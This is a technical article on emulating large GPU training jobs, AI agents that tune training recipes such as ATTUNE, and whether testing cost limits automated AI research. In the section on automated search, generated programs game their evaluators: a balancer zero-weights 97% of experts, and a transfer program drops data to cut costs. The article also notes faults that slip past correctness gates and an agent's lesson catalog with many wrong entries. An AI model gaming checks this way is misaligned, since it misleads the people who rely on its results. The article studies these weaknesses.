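PrismLLM lets the engineer choose which ranks to run for real and imitates the rest. An imitated rank does no computation. It waits as long as the computation would have taken, then sends a real message through a modified version of NCCL. PrismLLM starts only the imitated ranks that exchange data directly with the real ones. In a job with 2,000 imitated ranks, this reduced the number of communication groups from 8,617 to 82.

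The imitated neighbours also have to supply the missing ranks' contribution to the sum. For example, if four ranks in a ring hold 1, 2, 3 and 4, and only the last two are real, the imitated neighbour sends 10 − 3 − 4 = 3. The real ranks add their own 3 and 4 and get 10, as they would in the full job.

### How close PrismLLM comes to real runs

Jia and colleagues compared PrismLLM, running on 16 to 48 GPUs, with real runs on 512, 1,024 and 2,048 GPUs. They used three mixture-of-experts models with 235 billion to 1 trillion parameters. PrismLLM's error in step time was 0.58% on average and 1.98% at most, and its errors in peak memory use were below 0.01%.

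Another test emulated a job on 8,192 GPUs with two nodes, or 16 GPUs, which is 0.2% of the hardware. At $2 per GPU-hour, the whole procedure costs $32 if it takes an hour, while half an hour on 8,192 real GPUs costs $8,192. The test measured how much time and hardware the emulation needs but didn't compare the result with a real run, so the accuracy figures apply only up to 2,048 GPUs.

How much hardware PrismLLM saves also depends on how the job grows. Adding copies of the model barely increases the work, because PrismLLM measures only one copy, but adding pipeline stages creates new ranks to measure. When Jia and colleagues went from 4 stages on 512 GPUs to 64 stages on 8,192, the emulation took about 13 times as long on the same two nodes. Keeping the time roughly constant would take 16 times as many GPUs as those two nodes have, or about 3% of the full cluster.

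Engineers mostly need to know which of two versions is faster. Jia and colleagues changed one setting at a time and compared the emulated step times with real ones.

| Setting | Real step time | Emulated step time |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 5.62 s | 5.70 s |
| No overlap of transfers between pipeline stages | 5.71 s | 5.82 s |
| Recomputing activations | 7.07 s | 7.21 s |
| No Flash Attention | 7.74 s | 7.70 s |
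| Optimizer state in main memory | 11.98 s | 11.61 s |

PrismLLM ranked all five correctly, including two that differed by only 1.6%. The last error was 3.1%, larger than any in the main tests.

The table shows roughly how accurate a tool must be to compare two versions. It gives the chance that the tool picks the faster version, assuming its errors for the two are independent and normally distributed. Guessing at random would be right 50% of the time.

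| Average error of the tool | 1% speedup | 3% speedup | 10% speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.58% | 83% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 1.9% | 62% | 81% | over 99% |
| 12% | 52% | 56% | 68% |

A simulator with a 1.9% error is good enough to find a 10% improvement but hardly helps with a 1% improvement. Comparisons between two similar versions may be more accurate than this suggests, because both versions often share the same error. If the simulator overestimates the speed of both by 5%, the comparison is still right. But if a change affects something the simulator leaves out, the simulator may show no difference at all.

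### What an emulator can and can't reveal

PrismLLM runs real code on some ranks, so it can expose problems that nobody modelled. After Alibaba adopted a new attention kernel, the longest sequence it could train on dropped by 13%. PrismLLM's memory snapshots showed that the kernel had divided memory into pieces too small for large arrays to reuse. In another case, engineers found temporary arrays that the code didn't release in time. A simulator would have needed a detailed model of PyTorch's memory manager to show either problem.

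PrismLLM needs working code and the right type of GPU, so it can't help with hardware that doesn't exist yet. A new parallelism scheme requires a new recording, although a faster kernel doesn't. PrismLLM also relies on every step performing the same operations, which isn't true of some reinforcement learning jobs. Engineers can't use it to check how well a model learns, because most ranks do no real computation. It doesn't reproduce congestion caused by the whole job's traffic, because most of that traffic is absent.

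Stragglers are a harder case. Jia and colleagues report an average error of only 0.65% for 1,024- and 2,048-GPU jobs with slow machines. To get this result, they first put machines with known performance problems into the full cluster and measured every operation on every rank for ten steps. PrismLLM then drew delays from these measurements and assigned them to different copies of the model.

The 0.65% result therefore shows that PrismLLM can calculate how known delays spread through a job, but not that it can predict which delays a new cluster will have. An engineer could still use it to estimate how a different pipeline schedule would perform with the stragglers measured last month, without slowing down a production job. But a new kernel that makes the GPUs run hotter could cause slowdowns missing from those measurements.

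PrismLLM can find an unknown slow machine if that machine runs the real ranks. One production job at Alibaba started with a step time of 6.38 seconds instead of the expected 5.63. Engineers paired up the machines and ran PrismLLM twice on each pair, so that each machine took a turn running the real ranks while the other acted as the assistant. The step time was 6.40 seconds on one machine, compared with a median of 5.70 on the others. The slow machine had overheated and reduced its GPUs' clock speed. Each pass took about 20 minutes, so checking 2,048 GPUs in both roles would use about 1,400 GPU-hours, or $2,700. Because the emulator was checking the health of the whole cluster, it no longer saved many GPUs.

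### One rank on one GPU

Wang, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *A Distributed View from a Single GPU*, go further and run just one rank. Their emulator, RankLens, runs the training program as if it were part of the full job. When the program starts a collective, RankLens waits for as long as that collective took in an earlier recording, then reports that the collective has finished without sending any data. If that collective wasn't recorded, RankLens estimates the time from similar ones.

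In tests that imitated jobs on 8 to 64 GPUs, the step time was always within 5% of the real job's, whether the tests used recorded or estimated times. Recording the times slowed the real job by less than 4%.

RankLens can also replay the data that a rank received. In one test on two GPUs, the researchers put a NaN into one rank's gradient and recorded what the other rank received from the all-reduce. RankLens then replayed the recording on a single GPU and reproduced the damaged parameter, with all other values matching exactly. Engineers can pause the program at that point and inspect the numbers with an ordinary debugger, which they could hardly do in a production job. The recording shows how the bad value affects one rank, but not which other rank sent it.

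RankLens is less reliable for measuring speedups because it doesn't perform real communication. The researchers changed a small program so that it did other work while waiting for a collective. This made the step 23.6% shorter in RankLens but only 14.8% shorter on two real GPUs. They attribute the gap to competition between computation and communication on the same GPU, which RankLens doesn't fully capture. This change was still worth adopting, but one with a smaller benefit might look worthwhile in RankLens and gain nothing in production.

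### 96,000 ranks without a GPU

Some software can run at full size without GPUs. One example is the code that starts a job, because CPUs do most of its work. Si and colleagues tested it by substituting imitations for the libraries that control the GPUs and the fast network. The rest of NCCL ran unmodified on ordinary servers. At 32 processes per server, 3,072 CPU servers could run 96,000 ranks.

Meta's emulation exposed the overflowing queue that silently dropped connections beyond 64,000 ranks. Meta then changed the software to retry failed connections, waiting longer after each attempt. The emulation also exposed the quadratic start-up steps and some code that wasted CPU time by constantly checking for data.

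A simulator would probably have missed the dropped connections, because it would have reproduced them only if its developers had known about the queue and modeled its limit. The emulation revealed them because it used a real operating system and as many real connections as a full job would have.

Testing on CPU servers also saved a lot of GPU time. Each start on the real cluster would have cost at least $12,800, so testing ten attempted fixes there would have cost at least $128,000. The CPU servers cost money too, but Meta could use them while the GPUs were training a model.

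The emulated GPUs do no training, so this kind of emulation can't show how long a step takes or whether a new all-reduce algorithm is faster. It is useful for testing software whose behaviour depends mainly on the number of ranks, and it covers most of what an engineer needs to test in start-up code.

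## AI agents that tune training jobs

In the tests described so far, engineers decided what to try next. Since 2025, several companies have handed part of this work to AI agents, which are language models that can run commands, read the results and choose their next action. These agents tune recipes, which means they take a training job that already works and look for settings that make it faster. This tuning suits agents well because a short run is enough to score each attempt. The agent still has to tell a real gain from noise, and the faster job must still train the same model.

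### How Amazon's ATTUNE works

*ATTUNE* describes a tuner that Amazon uses for post-training, the further training of a model after its main run. A campaign tunes one model on one cluster within a fixed budget of GPU-hours. It starts from a working recipe and repeats this cycle:

1. The agent works out what limits the best recipe so far. It reads the step time, the memory use of each pipeline stage and the log. If the cause is still unclear, it profiles one rank per stage to see how the step divides into computation, communication, CPU work and waiting.
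2. It writes down which bottleneck a change should shrink, how, and by how much. Before it uses a setting, it reads the source code behind it, because one setting can silently override others.
3. It changes one setting, or one group of parallelism degrees that depend on each other.
4. A separate program refuses any change that it knows would alter what the model learns.
5. The job runs on the real cluster, for 14 steps in Amazon's main tests. The first four are a warm-up, and the other ten count.
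6. The new recipe becomes the best one only if it is more than 3% faster.

The cycle ends when the budget runs out or the agent has nothing promising left to try. ATTUNE then ships the fastest recipe that beats the original by more than 3% and passes a loss check. If no recipe does, the original stays in use.

The score is throughput per GPU:

score = tokens processed / (number of GPUs × time)

A recipe can therefore win by using fewer GPUs, even if the whole job gets no faster.

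Amazon ran each starting recipe at least five times to measure the noise and found a standard deviation of 0.5–1.3%. Each candidate gets only one run, so the luckiest of many equally fast recipes would look better than the rest. The 3% threshold, which Amazon raised to 3.9% for the noisiest recipe, guards against this with much less compute than the repeated runs needed to detect a 1% speedup. It also rejects small gains. Five improvements of 2% would together make a job 10% faster, but ATTUNE would treat each of them as a tie.

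Ordinary scripts, rather than the agent, take the measurements, count every run against the budget and pick the winner. They also block any recipe from running twice, so after a crash the agent has to look for the cause instead of retrying.

### One campaign, run by run

GLM-4.5 is a mixture-of-experts model with 355 billion parameters. Its public recipe was for H100s. Amazon ran it on 128 of NVIDIA's newer B200 GPUs, and each run took about half an hour. The table shows one of three campaigns.

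| Run | Change | Tokens per second per GPU | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Public recipe | 728 | |
| 1 | 16 pipeline stages instead of 8, 8-way expert parallelism instead of 16-way | 708 | Tie |
| 2 | No tensor parallelism, 8 stages | | Out of memory |
| 3 | No tensor parallelism, 16 stages | | Out of memory |
| 4 | Run 3 with full recomputation | 1,073 | New best |
| 5 | Run 4 with 8 stages and 16-way expert parallelism | About 668 | Stopped early |
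| 6 | Run 4 with the layers divided differently | About 1,083 | Stopped early |
| 7 | Run 4 with other software for sending tokens to experts | About 1,022 | Stopped early |
| 8 | Run 4 with two pieces of the model per pipeline rank | 1,090 | Tie, but fastest |
| 9 | Run 4 with 2-way context parallelism | About 602 | Stopped early |

In the first run, the agent confined the exchange of tokens between experts to a single node. This made no difference, so the agent concluded that the placement of the experts didn't matter. It then tried to reduce communication by removing tensor parallelism, but the job ran out of memory twice. The agent traced the shortage to the activations and turned on full recomputation. This normally slows training, but the agent expected little slowdown here because the GPUs were often idle between kernels. Throughput rose by 47%.

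Run 5 moved the expert exchange back across nodes and was 38% slower than run 4. The agent then concluded that its first finding was wrong for the faster recipe. The original recipe had been so slow that the extra time for the exchange didn't show up in the results. A setting that makes no difference on one recipe can matter a lot on another, so an agent that changes one thing at a time has to retest some settings.

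In a final measurement, the recipe from run 8 was 54.7% faster than the public one. The campaign used 626 GPU-hours, or about $1,250 at $2 per GPU-hour. The other two campaigns never tried combining 16 stages with full recomputation and no tensor parallelism, and they ended with gains of only 22% and 25%. ATTUNE instructs the agent to retry a layout with its memory-saving settings on before giving up on it, but does not enforce this.

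### Where the gains were large and where there were none

Amazon tested ATTUNE on eight public recipes. The last four rows give averages over three campaigns, and the others come from one campaign each.

| Model | GPUs | Starting recipe | Gain | GPU-hours used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 8 H100s | NVIDIA benchmark | 10% | 37 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 8 H100s | NVIDIA benchmark | 17% | 18 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 8 H100s | NVIDIA benchmark | 7% | 24 |
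| Llama-3.1-70B | 64 H100s | NVIDIA benchmark | 26% | 133 |
| MiniMax-M2 | 64 B200s | For reinforcement learning on 128 GPUs | 164% | 204 |
| GLM-4.5 | 128 B200s | For H100s | 34% | 669 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 128 B200s | Vendor benchmark for this hardware | 7% | 394 |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 128 H100s | Vendor benchmark for this hardware | None | 173 |

The gain depended mostly on how badly the starting recipe fitted the job. MiniMax-M2's recipe kept the optimizer state in CPU memory, which was unnecessary on the B200s. Tuning raised the job's MFU from 3.2% to 8.5%, still less than a tenth of the hardware's peak. On Mixtral, where a vendor had already tuned the recipe for the same GPUs, none of the three campaigns produced a better one.

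A recipe can gain little from tuning and still run well below the best possible speed. NVIDIA reports 661 tokens per second per GPU for its Llama-3.1-405B recipe in its own training software. The same recipe reached 395 in Amazon's software, and ATTUNE raised that to 422. Part of the difference comes from extra work that Amazon's software does between steps, which ATTUNE can't remove because it changes only settings, not code.

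The campaigns paid for themselves quickly. The training time needed to recover the cost of a campaign is

days = GPU-hours used / (GPUs × 24 × (1 − 1/(1 + gain)))

This is 669 / (128 × 24 × 0.25), or about 0.9 days, for GLM-4.5, 0.2 days for MiniMax-M2, and two days for Llama-3.1-405B. The language model added about $58 to the cost of each MiniMax-M2 campaign and $112 to each GLM-4.5 campaign, which is small compared with the cost of the GPU time.

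In production, ATTUNE made nine Amazon jobs 1.7 times as fast per GPU on average, compared with recipes that Amazon's experts had tuned. The largest gain was 3.9 times, but that job ran on half as many GPUs as before, so its total speed only about doubled. The nine jobs cover three models, all of which Amazon also used to develop ATTUNE, so they are weaker evidence than the recipes for models new to ATTUNE.

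None of the public-recipe tests used more than 128 GPUs. Fernandez and colleagues found that the best parallelism scheme can change between 128 and 2,048 GPUs, so these recipes may not be the right ones for a much larger job. The method could still be used at that size, but each attempt would cost far more.

### Comparison with other tuners

Amazon gave four other tuners the same budget and correctness checks as ATTUNE. OptiCo uses four language-model agents to adjust a fixed list of 11 settings, and Amazon ran it with the same model as ATTUNE. Random search picks settings without using earlier scores. Bayesian optimization fits a statistical model to the scores so far and uses it to choose the next attempt. The fourth tuner adds a filter that skips recipes likely to run out of memory.

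| Tuner | MiniMax-M2: gain | GPU-hours | Launches | GLM-4.5: gain | GPU-hours | Launches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATTUNE | 164% | 203 | 13 | 34% | 669 | 8 |
| OptiCo | 22% | 386 | 26 | 0% | 1,407 | 23 |
| Bayesian optimization | 47% | 492 | 35 | 2% | 1,675 | 20 |
| The same with a memory filter | 56% | 489 | 23 | 4% | 1,695 | 14 |
| Random search | 33% | 487 | 38 | 8% | 1,688 | 23 |

The searches without an agent wasted many of their runs. On MiniMax-M2, 67% of random search's launches failed, compared with 23% of ATTUNE's. The memory filter cut Bayesian optimization's failures from 53% to 4%, but most of the recipes that passed the filter on GLM-4.5 were too slow to be worth finishing.

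OptiCo can choose from only a short list of changes, which explains some of its poor results. It can't move the optimizer state out of CPU memory, a change that accounts for about a third of ATTUNE's gain on MiniMax-M2. On GLM-4.5, however, OptiCo could have reached a recipe within 2% of ATTUNE's best but did not find it.

Each tuner ran only three campaigns per model. There are 20 ways to split six results into two groups of three, so the lowest possible p-value is 1/20, or 0.05, even when every campaign by one tuner beats every campaign by the other. ATTUNE reached this limit in every comparison but one. The exception was on GLM-4.5, where one random search gained 23.4%, slightly more than ATTUNE's worst campaign. Both models also had starting recipes that fitted badly. On a recipe like Mixtral's, where ATTUNE found no improvement, the choice of tuner might not matter.

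Amazon then tested ATTUNE with parts removed, using two other models on eight GPUs. Without its instructions and its catalog of earlier lessons, half of all launches failed, and the average gain fell from 88% to 67% on GLM-4.7-Flash and from 49% to 43% on Nemotron-3-Nano. Limiting the agent to OptiCo's 11 settings had a larger effect on GLM-4.7-Flash, cutting the gain to 18%, but hardly changed the gain on Nemotron-3-Nano. Hiding the logs and profiles lowered the gains to 73% and 48%, but neither drop was statistically significant, so these tests don't establish that the agent is effective because it diagnoses bottlenecks.

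The catalog was unreliable. When Amazon checked 155 lessons from the development campaigns against the campaign records, 31 were wrong and 11 more had no support. One of the weaker GLM-4.5 campaigns had relied on a wrong lesson about tensor parallelism. A person now reviews each lesson before it enters the catalog. The lessons can still be useful, because a newer language model, asked without the catalog, contradicted about a quarter of the entries that survived review. For example, it predicted a large combined gain from several settings that fuse or overlap operations, but in the campaigns these settings had given no gain or made performance worse.

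### What the correctness gate misses

A faster recipe can change what a model learns without causing an error, so a tuner that checks only whether the job runs would accept it. One speed setting for mixture-of-experts models drops tokens when too many arrive at the same expert. Another setting, which appears to affect only communication, also makes the software add up gradients less precisely.

Before a run, ATTUNE's gate checks the settings against a list of 182 prohibited settings and against known software bugs. After the run, it compares the loss at the first step with the original recipe's and rejects a difference of more than 5%. Both recipes start with the same parameters and data, so correct changes affect this loss only through rounding, by less than 2% in Amazon's tests. Shifting the labels by one token changed it by at least 190%.

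*ATTUNE* reports that the gate passed all 460 legitimate runs and caught all 29 forbidden settings and all five faults in the forward pass. But 19 of the 29 were the same fault, a way of dividing layers that loaded the wrong parameters. The list catches only faults that somebody has already found, and Amazon added this one after the agent had tried it.

The gate missed all nine faults in the group that mainly affects the update. In five of them, the software skipped part of the gradient all-reduce. The first loss is computed before the first update, so it was identical with and without the fault.

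Comparing later losses doesn't solve the problem, because the losses of two runs of the same recipe could differ by 16.5% within a few steps on GLM-4.7-Flash. NVIDIA's standard test for comparing loss curves rejected 151 of 702 pairs of runs that used identical recipes. Amazon trained one shipped recipe for 1,000 steps. Near the end, its loss differed from the original recipe's by 0.89% on average, about the same as the 0.93% between two runs of the shipped recipe, and the speedup held. That is good evidence for one recipe, but it takes many more steps than a 14-step test.

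The tensor-parallelism bug that wasted a trillion tokens of training at Hugging Face would probably have passed this gate, because ATTUNE treats a change in tensor parallelism as safe and a model with random parameters starts with about the same loss with or without the bug.

The missed faults matter less for ATTUNE, which can only change settings, than for an agent that writes code. Changing settings offers few ways to skip part of an all-reduce, but an agent writing a new collective could easily do so by mistake.

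### Agents that advise instead of testing

Running each candidate change on the cluster is the most reliable way to evaluate it, but also the most expensive. An agent can instead recommend changes based on the profile of an earlier run.

*ASAP* (Ding, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system at Google. One agent finds the bottleneck in the profile. Another looks up similar cases and written advice, then proposes three ways of dividing the model, with reasons. An engineer can review the proposals or try them on the hardware.

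Google tested ASAP on three jobs with 16 to 512 TPUs, and ASAP's first choice matched the human experts' choice each time. In a job limited by memory bandwidth, ASAP proposed dividing the model four ways instead of dividing the sequences, which raised throughput by a factor of 1.43. In another job, the proposed change cut step time by 28%, but ASAP's database of past solutions already included that case. In the third, throughput rose by a factor of 2.58, but the experts had also increased the batch size, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the change ASAP proposed.

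Three matches are encouraging but limited evidence. In every case the experts had already improved on the starting recipe, so the test doesn't show what ASAP recommends when a recipe needs no change. The test also can't show whether ASAP would ever beat the experts.

*PROMPTS*, by Ding, Han and colleagues, presents a related system from some of the same researchers, for running finished models as well as training them. According to *ATTUNE*, this system also returns three recommendations for a person to review, and checks only that they compile. Producing the recommendations uses very little GPU time, but someone still has to find out whether they work.

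### The same loop with different settings

CCL-Search, from Cornell University, tests candidate recipes by running them. *CCL-Bench 1.0* (Ding, Oh and colleagues, 2026) describes how a language model rewrites a short program that generates the recipe. After each run, the model receives the score and the full history of attempts, then revises the program. The user chooses which settings the model may change.

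Cornell reports a search that tuned the training of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model in two frameworks on 16 GPUs, with 15 attempts in each framework. It varied three parallelism degrees, the micro-batch size and whether to recompute activations. It didn't tune a collective communication library (CCL), whereas AutoCCL searches NCCL's algorithms, protocols and channels, according to Song and colleagues.

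The best step time was 1.50 seconds in TorchTitan and 0.44 seconds in Megatron-LM. TorchTitan's best recipe took 1.3 seconds in Megatron-LM, about three times as long as Megatron-LM's own best. Changing the framework therefore made a bigger difference than most of the gains in Amazon's tests, and an agent that has to keep the framework can't find this improvement. A published recipe can also perform poorly in different software if it isn't tuned again.

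### Scoring recipes without the full cluster

AMD's Primus Tuning Agent scores training recipes without running them at full scale. It uses the projections from *Beyond the Trial-and-Error Loop*, which are based on timings from a few GPUs. In a search for a recipe to train Mixtral-8x22B on 32 GPUs, a fixed program first tried 12 recipes, changing one kind of setting at a time. A language model then proposed 18 more that combined changes. A memory estimate ruled out 7 of the 30 before they used any GPU time, and the search took about half an hour on one node.

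The best recipe had a projected speed of 4,908 tokens per second per GPU and a measured speed of 4,402. That is 27% faster than AMD's published figure, but some of the gain may come from the number format alone, because the published run used 16-bit numbers and the new recipe used 8-bit ones. AMD says teams must check whether such a recipe still trains the model properly.

An error of 10% does little harm if the projection still ranks the recipes correctly. AMD compared projected and measured speeds for 7 to 9 recipes on each of three models, and the projection identified the fastest recipe for all three. On one model, it misordered a few recipes whose speeds were within about 9% of each other. The projection works well for choosing among very different recipes, but engineers would still need real runs to confirm a gain of a few percent.

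AMD also found that the best recipe's projected speed was 36% higher when the agent scored recipes with timings from real GPUs than with a pure simulation. Replacing AMD's agent with a plain coding agent that used the same timings lowered the projected speed by only about 9%. These figures are projections, not results from runs on the full cluster, but they suggest that better measurements can help more than a better-organized agent.

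In tuning DeepSeek-V3 training for 1,024 GPUs, Primus raised the projected speed by 50% by enlarging the batch until memory was full. ATTUNE would have rejected this change because a larger batch affects how the model learns. Gains from different tuners are hard to compare when only some may change the batch size.

Alibaba uses its emulator, PrismLLM, to score training recipes, which are combinations of settings for a job. Jia and colleagues report more than 100,000 recipes for Alibaba's production jobs, of which over a thousand could work. An automated controller proposes a recipe, and the emulator returns its model FLOPs utilization (MFU) and its use of memory, the network and the GPUs' arithmetic units. The controller uses these measurements to update its estimates and choose the next recipe.

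In one search, the controller began storing some data for the expert exchange instead of recomputing it. MFU fell, although peak memory use hardly changed. The controller kept storing the data and compared two rules for freeing memory. One rule left more room on the GPU. The controller used that room for longer sequences and reached the best MFU of the search. A test that recorded only peak memory use would have shown no difference between the two rules.

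The emulator used 87.5% fewer GPU-hours than downscaled tests with one copy of the model. The best recipe had a 3.1% higher MFU than the recipe Alibaba's experts had tuned. It was the best of many attempts, so luck may account for part of the gain. On a training run that costs as much as DeepSeek-V3's, a real gain of 3.1% would save about $170,000.

Both gains are over experts, but Alibaba's 3.1% is far smaller than Amazon's 1.7 times, probably because the experts had left much more to improve in Amazon's jobs, some of which kept data in CPU memory unnecessarily. Teams have strong reasons to tune large pretraining runs carefully, so Alibaba's figure is probably a better guide to what an agent can add to those runs.

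### Failures and new code

All these systems choose settings for training software that people wrote. None of them writes new recovery or communication code or diagnoses hardware failures in a production job. They do handle some failures that they cause themselves. For example, ATTUNE's agent traced its memory shortage on GLM-4.5 to a particular kind of data and found a way around it. But that failure happened on every attempt, which made it much easier to diagnose than a GPU that malfunctions once in 50 runs.

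ByteRobust already automates part of the work of finding faulty machines without such an agent. PrismLLM also helped find an overheating machine at Alibaba, but engineers planned that search.

An agent could write a change to recovery software and test it with injected faults on a small cluster. Scoring the change would be harder than scoring a recipe, which gets one number after 14 steps, because recovery software has to work for many kinds of failure, including some that no injector imitates. For communication code, speed is easy to measure, but the agent also needs a check that catches errors in the update, and ATTUNE's gate failed to do this nine times out of nine.

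## Does the cost of testing hold back automated research?

An agent that writes new infrastructure code has to find out whether each version is faster and still trains the model correctly. If every answer takes thousands of GPUs, testing could limit progress however quickly the agent writes. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Automated search works by trying many candidates, so each trial has to be cheap.
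2. Some effects of a change appear only on a large cluster, so testing for them needs the cluster.
3. Large clusters are few and busy.
4. AI will therefore speed up work on training infrastructure less than it speeds up the writing of code.

### How many trials a search needs

Good evidence for the first premise comes from researchers who are optimistic about automated search. Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Barbarians at the Gate* that AI is well suited to making computer systems faster. In their method, a language model writes a program, an evaluator runs and scores it, and the best programs go into the prompt for the next attempt. Anyone can check a speedup by running the system and timing it. Correctness is often easy to check too. For example, a test can confirm that a load balancer assigns every task to a machine. The code that needs changing is usually short, and a simulator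 can often replace the real system.

The same group tried ten problems in an extended paper, *Let the Barbarians In* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025). Each search made 100 attempts, took between one and eight hours and cost at most $30. One problem was close to training infrastructure. In a mixture-of-experts model, some experts are busier than others, so a balancer sets how many copies of each to keep and which GPUs hold them. The search found a balancer that spread the load as evenly as a proprietary one and ran 13 times as fast. The search took five hours and cost at most $15, or three minutes and at most 15 cents per attempt. A half-hour test on 16,384 GPUs costs about 100,000 times as much as one of those attempts.

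Both papers describe large-scale training as a poor fit for this method. A search may need thousands of attempts, and Cheng and colleagues say evaluations on large testbeds make the search "prohibitively slow or expensive".

Their experiments also show why a quick but careless test isn't enough. One program achieved a nearly perfect balance by giving 97% of the experts zero weight, until the researchers required at least one copy of each. In a data-transfer problem, a program cut costs by 90% by leaving out some of the data. A collective that skips some gradients would look faster for the same reason, and ATTUNE's correctness gate missed that fault. An agent that writes collectives therefore needs a stricter check, which may take longer than the timing run.

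Noise increases the number of runs needed. In a network simulation where start times varied by up to 10 milliseconds, one search program rejected 89–97% of the candidates. Cheng and colleagues recommend scoring each candidate by the median of several evaluations. This costs little on a laptop, but on a full cluster, at $16,384 per evaluation, three evaluations cost $49,152.

The case that testing costs hold back automated research is weaker for an agent that chooses its trials well. On GLM-4.5, *ATTUNE* used fewer launches than the other tuners, and each of its campaigns found a recipe at least 20% faster before spending 30% of its budget. The number of trials needed therefore depends on the agent choosing them, and better models may need fewer.

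A stronger model might propose fewer bad designs, but it can't make each trial shorter, because the system still has to warm up and settle before anyone can measure it. *From Token Bills to Benchmark Weeks* (Zheng, Srivastava et al., 2026) describes agents that design data systems such as key-value stores. Benchmarking one candidate took about four hours, so 100 candidates would take about 17 days, and whole searches ran for weeks. These systems were databases, so slow evaluation isn't unique to GPU clusters.

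### Filtering candidates before the full test

The second premise is true of some effects, such as congestion from a whole job's traffic, but a search doesn't have to run every candidate on the cluster to check for them. Cheng and colleagues propose cascading evaluators: a rough cost model scores all the candidates, more detailed simulators and emulators test the better ones, and only the best candidates reach the real system.

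The table applies this to 1,000 training recipes. The compute per projection comes from AMD's search, which scored 30 recipes in half an hour on one node. The emulation figure assumes that each recipe takes an hour on 16 GPUs.

| Stage | Candidates | GPU-hours per candidate | Total GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projection from one node | 1,000 | 0.13 | 130 |
| Emulation on 16 GPUs | 50 | 16 | 800 |
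| Half an hour on 16,384 GPUs | 5 | 8,192 | 40,960 |

The search uses about 42,000 GPU-hours, or $84,000. Testing all 1,000 recipes on the full cluster would use 8.2 million GPU-hours. Almost all of the search's cost comes from the last five tests, so testing ten times as many recipes in the first stage would add only 3% to the total.

AMD's tuning agent already automates the early stages. According to *Beyond the Trial-and-Error Loop*, its language model can propose up to 25 recipes in each of four rounds. A memory estimate runs before the projection and saves about 25 minutes each time it rules out a recipe.

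A cascade can't recover a good candidate that an early stage has thrown out. In the earlier all-reduce example, recursive doubling saved about 1 ms on 64 ranks and more than 300 ms on 16,384. A filter that timed each candidate on 64 GPUs would probably reject it. If the best candidate has a 90% chance of passing each of the two early stages, it reaches the cluster 81% of the time, but only 25% of the time if the chance is 50%. Adding tests at the end doesn't improve these odds. The early stages therefore have to predict how a candidate will behave at full size, so someone must already understand what changes with scale.

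Zheng and colleagues suggest adding a "pre-critic", a language model that reads each candidate's code and decides whether it is worth benchmarking. It wouldn't see the reasoning of the agent that wrote the code, because models tend to favour their own work. They haven't tested the idea, and they point out that wasting a benchmark and discarding a breakthrough have very different consequences.

Llama 3's 54 days of training on 16,384 GPUs took about 21 million GPU-hours. A 3% speedup from the start would have saved about 620,000 of them. Detecting a speedup of that size takes about four half-hour runs on the same GPUs, or 33,000 GPU-hours, if the runs vary by 1%. The test is therefore worth running if the candidate has more than about a 5% chance of being 3% faster. A filter that discards every candidate unlikely to be faster would be too strict, because it would reject some that are worth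 testing.

### What a full-size search costs compared with the run

Scaling up one of Amazon's tuning campaigns gives the strongest counterexample to the argument. *ATTUNE* reports an average of 669 GPU-hours per campaign for GLM-4.5 on 128 GPUs. With the same run times on 16,384 GPUs, a campaign would use

669 × 16,384 / 128 ≈ 86,000 GPU-hours

The campaign costs about $171,000, which is about five hours of the cluster's time, or 0.4% of Llama 3's 54 days. Any speedup above 0.4% would repay it. A 3% speedup, about the smallest that ATTUNE accepts, would save seven times what the campaign cost.

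The number of GPUs cancels out of this comparison. A cluster 128 times as large makes each test 128 times as expensive, but a given speedup also saves 128 times as much. The comparison therefore depends on how long the search takes relative to the training run.

| Half-hour tests on the full cluster | Cluster time | Share of Llama 3's 54 days | Speedup needed to repay the search |
|---|---|---|---|
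| 10 | 5 hours | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| 100 | 50 hours | 3.9% | 4.0% |
| 1,000 | 21 days | 39% | 63% |

An agent can therefore afford to run ten tests at full size, but if it needs a thousand, it must first use a cascade to remove most of the candidates.

The assumption of equal run times could make the estimate too high or too low. A GLM-4.5 step took about 90 seconds with the original recipe, so the 14 steps took 21 of the roughly 29 minutes in each run. At Llama 3's pace, 14 steps would take less than a minute and a half, and a campaign might use far fewer GPU-hours. But the cluster could also sit idle while the agent is reasoning. Amazon's GLM-4.5 campaigns lasted 6.4 hours on average, and reserving 16,384 GPUs for that long would take 105,000 GPU-hours. At Llama 3's failure rate, one or two hardware failures would probably also interrupt the campaign. Even if these problems doubled the GPU-hours,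 the total would stay below 1% of those used in the full training run.

It is less certain that the agent would find a speedup. ATTUNE found no improvement on Mixtral, and engineers usually tune their largest runs carefully. If the only possible outcomes were a 3% speedup and no speedup, the campaign would need at least a 14% chance of success to be worth running. Nobody has published such a campaign on 16,384 GPUs, so the actual chance is unknown.

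This calculation also weakens the third premise. A test on a busy cluster is expensive because it displaces training, but it can still be worth more than that training. The cluster does limit how fast changes can be tested, since it can run at most 48 half-hour tests a day, however many agents are writing code for it.

At least one researcher complained about such queues before agents could do much of this work. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports March 2024 interviews with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies. One said that experiments were already waiting for compute, so more labor wouldn't bring enormous speedups. This is one person's account of AI experiments in general.

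Agents could avoid some of the queue by trying changes on the training run itself, as ByteDance's engineers do. A timing test then takes little extra compute, but an undetected bug would damage the real model. A company would need much better correctness checks before it let agents do this unsupervised.

### Why the sum fails for rare faults

The same calculation gives a very different result for software that handles rare faults. At Llama 3's failure rate, a job that uses 86,000 GPU-hours has about an 81% chance of at least one interruption of any kind. At the rate Meta traced interruptions to silent data corruption (SDC), the job has about a 2% chance of at least one SDC interruption.

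If an agent wrote a better SDC detector, testing it on ten natural events would take 35 million GPU-hours, more than one and a half times the whole Llama 3 run. If each of Meta's six SDC interruptions wasted half an hour of cluster time, preventing all six would have saved 49,000 GPU-hours. The test would use about 700 times that much compute. An undetected error that ruins a model could waste far more compute than these interruptions did, but nobody knows how often that happens.

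A speedup helps in every step, so a few steps are enough to measure it. Recovery software helps only when something breaks, so testing it without injected faults means waiting for failures. At Meta's rate, ten clusters of 16,384 GPUs would together have ten silent data corruption (SDC) events in about nine days. If their operators shared records, they could collect this evidence from their normal training.

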